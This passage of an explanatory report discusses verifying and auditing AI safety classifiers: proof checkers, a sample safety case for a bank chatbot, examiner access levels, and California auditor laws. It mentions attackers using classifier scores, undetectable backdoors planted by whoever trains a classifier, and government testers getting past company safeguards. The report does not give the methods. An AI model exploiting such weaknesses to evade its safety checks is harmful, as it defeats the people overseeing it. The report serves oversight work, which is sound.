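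If the pair Eli and Ana is added to the list, the program returns "no" along with the cycle Ana, Ben, Cem, Dee, Eli and back to Ana. The colours would have to alternate around the cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of pupils. The checker only has to confirm that each neighbouring pair is on the list and that the number of pupils in the cycle is odd. It doesn't matter in either case how the program found its answer, or whether it has bugs that affect other lists.

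A counterexample from a neural-network verifier is evidence of this kind, since anyone can run the network on it. A claim that there are no counterexamples needs a proof. Suppose a small network computes y = ReLU(x) − x, and the verifier claims that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The proof assumes that y is greater than 1 and considers two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, so y = 0. This contradicts the assumption.
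- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so y = −x and the assumption says −x > 1. Adding x ≥ −1 gives 0 > 0, which is impossible.

A proof-producing verifier writes down the cases and which inequalities to add. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and does the additions, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The verifier may need complicated code and a long search to find the proof, but a bug in that code can't make a correct checker accept a false proof.

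The proofs can be very long, because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, and 30 of them could require about a billion. *SoundnessBench* points out that existing methods are also tied to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to check most others. A proof in exact arithmetic also describes the network as computed exactly, which may differ from the network that runs.

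### What remains to be trusted

A proof checker removes the need to trust the verifier. People still have to trust the checker, the hardware and software it runs on, and the mathematical argument that links the evidence to the answer, and they need to know that the network in the proof is the one in use. This trusted core is much smaller than a verifier. The checker for the pupils needs only a few lines of code, which several people could read or prove correct by hand.

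The core also includes the stated property. VNN-COMP specifications describe the counterexamples to look for, and a verifier reports success if no input fits the description. Suppose a developer means to require an input between 0 and 1 but swaps the limits, so that it has to be at least 1 and at most 0. No number fits, so whatever the network does, the verifier correctly reports no counterexamples, and a checker would approve the proof.

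Tools can also interpret the same specification differently. The competition's original specification format had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed in subtle ways. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared software for reading specifications. These changes make it more likely that all the tools check the same property, but they can't show that the property is the right one.

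Suppose the school's first list, with four pairs, should also have included Ana and Cem. The program puts them both in the red class, and the checker approves because every listed pair is separated. No division would separate every pair on the full list, because Ana, Ben and Cem form an odd cycle. The checker can't detect this, because it receives only the list, the answer and the evidence. If another school had the same list and only those four pairs to separate, the checker would receive the same information and would have to give the same verdict, which would be correct only for the second school.

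The same argument applies to any checker of a safety classifier, however powerful. Two companies could give the checker the same classifier, formal policy and proof while intending to forbid different things. A record of their past decisions would help only with the cases it covers.

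## Who outside the developer checks a classifier, and with what access?

An outside examiner needs a specific claim to check and enough access to check it. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out the claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The examiner can then see which part of the argument each piece of evidence supports and which parts have no evidence, though writing a safety case doesn't make the evidence stronger.

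### A safety case for one classifier

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who measures how much effort people need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The safety case's main claim is therefore about real-world harm. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, published the same year, AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan further assessment after release, and explain why all this is enough.

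A case for a single classifier can make a narrower claim. The bank in the earlier example, whose chatbot must not reveal customers' details, might write this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, classifier 3.2 at threshold 0.4 misses fewer than 1% of violations |
| Policy | Version 7, which forbids revealing customers' names, addresses and balances |
| Inputs covered | Single replies in English, up to 500 words |
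| Evidence for the written policy | Privacy staff ruled on 200 new cases, and the policy gave the same verdicts |
| Evidence for the labels | Two people labelled each test reply separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| Evidence for the classifier | It caught all 300 violations in a random sample from the bank's collection |
| Evidence for the test software | It found all 20 misses that staff had planted in a trial run |
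| Assumptions | Future violations resemble the collection, and nobody is trying to evade the classifier |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Any change to the policy, classifier or threshold, or a confirmed miss of a kind absent from the collection |

The 300 violations support a bound just under 1%, by the zero-miss formula. An examiner should be less confident in the whole argument than in any one row. If she is 95% confident in each of the four kinds of evidence, her confidence that all four are right could be as low as 80%.

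Version 7 permits the chatbot to reveal that a customer has cancer, and none of the conditions for withdrawing the case applies if it does. The bank should also require staff to withdraw the case if they find a reply that the policy permits but its writers would have wanted to block.

### Assertions that a program can read

A safety case written as a document can easily fall out of date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes storing each claim as a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so a program can detect whether someone has replaced the classifier since the test. The bank could put the policy version and the language in the context field.

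A separate set of rules determines what happens when a value changes. In Zhao's example, a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents must keep its factual error rate below 3%. When monitoring finds a rate of 5%, the system alerts engineers and also restores the previous version because the rate is above 4%. The bank could automate several of its conditions for withdrawal in the same way. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a wrong label or a gap in the policy. For judgements that are hard to measure, Zhao suggests that the system require an expert's signed review before release.

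Zhao also gives rules for combining records when developers combine components. For two models that vote together, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the suggested conservative rule gives the pair the lower score. This can be too generous for classifiers, because the right rule depends on how the system uses their verdicts. Suppose one classifier catches 80% of violations and the other catches 60%. If the system blocks a text only when both flag it, the pair could catch as few as 40%. If either can block a text alone, the pair catches at least 80%. Zhao's case study uses invented figures and doesn't include a safety classifier.

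### What each kind of access allows

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, point out that traditional assurance methods assume an examiner can inspect the whole application. Companies that keep their models closed don't allow this, and training data can be too large to assess even when an examiner has all of it. For a classifier, the main kinds of access are these:

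| Access | What an examiner can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Which of her own texts get through | Whether the classifier or the guarded model caused a refusal |
| Scores | How close each text came to the threshold, and what other thresholds would do | Whether a text that passed was a violation |
| Written policy | Whether the policy forbids a text that passed, and which harms it omits | How labellers interpreted the policy |
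| Training data | Wrong labels, missing categories, and test items that the developer also used for training | What the classifier learned from the data |
| Weights | How that exact classifier behaves on any text she tries, as often as she likes | Whether the public service uses the same weights |
| Production logs | What people really send, and how much the classifier blocks | How many violations passed, until someone labels a sample |

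These kinds of access can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because an examiner who has the weights but not the policy can't identify any violations. For an examiner who can only send queries, the policy may be the most useful addition. Without it, an examiner who gets the bank's chatbot to reveal a cancer diagnosis would report a fault in the classifier, when the fault is in version 7 of the policy.

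Some statistical methods need only the classifier's scores. Levy and Perl report that one of them, RoMA, estimated failure probabilities to within 1% of the exact values for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes where exact calculation took hours. Those networks had about 300 neurons and took only a few numbers as input, so the result is weak evidence of RoMA's accuracy on text. Scores also help attackers, as Redwood's editing tool showed, so a developer has a reason to share them only with examiners it trusts.

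Access to the weights may not be enough when the examiner doesn't trust whoever trained the classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of classifier can hide faults that no efficient examination will find. A bank that buys its classifier from an outside supplier therefore has to consider who trained it as well as how it performed.

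### Who has looked at classifiers in service

Researchers can examine openly released safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 without asking permission and publish whatever they find. The developer of a closed commercial model decides who gets more than query access to the classifiers around it.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had some of the widest access, which Anthropic and OpenAI described in September 2025. Anthropic gave the government testers versions of its system with and without safeguards, details of how the safeguards were designed and what policies they followed, and the classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off some safeguards so that testers could study others separately.

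The testers found ways past the safeguards, and both companies made changes. The companies' announcements describe some of the weaknesses and repairs but give no miss rate for any classifier. Withholding details is understandable for attacks that might still work, but an outsider can't use these examinations to fill in a safety case like the bank's. She learns that skilled people tested the safeguards, but not which policy version they tested against or how many violations still got through.

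### What the law requires

On September 9, 2026, California adopted two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a category of government-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 1, 2029, only those on it may conduct a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois does require it, with annual audits from 2028 under SB 315.

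The official summaries of the California laws don't mention safety classifiers. SB 813 comes closest. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes its stated goal as evaluating whether safeguards perform as intended. Under AB 1405, a covered audit assesses the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer's framework promises a classifier for biological misuse, an auditor might check that the classifier exists and runs but not measure how much misuse it misses.

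An audit report under AB 1405 must include the audit's scope, results and limitations, and say whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor could fit most of the bank's safety case under those headings. But the summaries contain no maximum miss rate. Levy and Perl also argue that no major regulatory framework, including the EU's AI Act, gives a numerical level of acceptable risk or a technical method for showing that a system meets it.

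Developers may still want an audit in case someone sues them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early draft of the bill would have led courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, and Mondaq notes that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. A court that gave an audit much weight would need to ask what it covered, because an audit of a company's paperwork is poor evidence that its classifier would have caught the text at issue.

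The rules may soon change. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, moved the deadline for publishing SB 813's approval criteria up to May 1, 2027, and the registry's deadline up to December 1, 2027. It also asked for advice on placing auditors inside the laboratories, where they could have much better access to logs and weights. The resulting recommendations, published in November, were that the state should set baseline standards and make independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

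These are still proposals. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the proposals and that he planned another executive order to help agencies prepare. The new legislature takes office on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants independent verification written into law.

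### Who chooses the auditor?

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date. They want the state to set the required outcomes and license private verifiers, which would compete to develop better tests. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets".

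AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under the leading proposals, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. A verifier that finds too many faults may lose the next contract. When checking a classifier, it could please its client without falsifying any results, by testing on easier violations or a narrower range of inputs.

Some evidence supports this concern. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and draws on earlier findings that auditors are lenient when the companies they audit choose them. It describes how the industries work but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested the concern more directly in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central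 fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the factories had hired, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things together, the result doesn't show how much the assignment mattered by itself.

AI auditors describe similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. AB 1405 bars auditors with a conflicting financial interest and stops them from evaluating their own earlier work, but auditors' hope of being hired again is harder to remove. The November recommendations therefore suggest that California consider having officials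 assign auditors. Hadfield was one of their four expert advisers.

Assigning examiners would require officials who can tell a good examiner from a bad one. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most governance audits and query-only tests to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

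AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a classifier's miss rate would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have reason to want an accurate figure. That incentive is weaker for very large harms because the policy limits what the insurer pays. If the limit is $1 billion and a missed violation causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss. Because insurers pay for missed violations but not for overblocking, they may push developers towards a stricter threshold than users would want. An insurer also needs the same access as any other examiner to find out what the classifier misses.

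### Checking the examiners

Other industries have bodies that check auditors and testing laboratories. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and reviews a selection of their audits. National accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends each laboratory a sample of the same material and compares its measurements with a reference value. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies both judge the audits and check the auditors for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants.

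A proficiency test would suit classifier auditors. An organizer could train a classifier with known faults, such as letting through violations written as stories, and give several auditors the same access and the same policy. Their reports would show which of them found the faults and how accurately they estimated the miss rate. The organizer would also have to include a classifier with no planted faults, since otherwise an auditor who reported faults in every classifier would score well. California will require independent verification organizations to demonstrate expertise, and it could make such a test part of the criteria due by May 2027.
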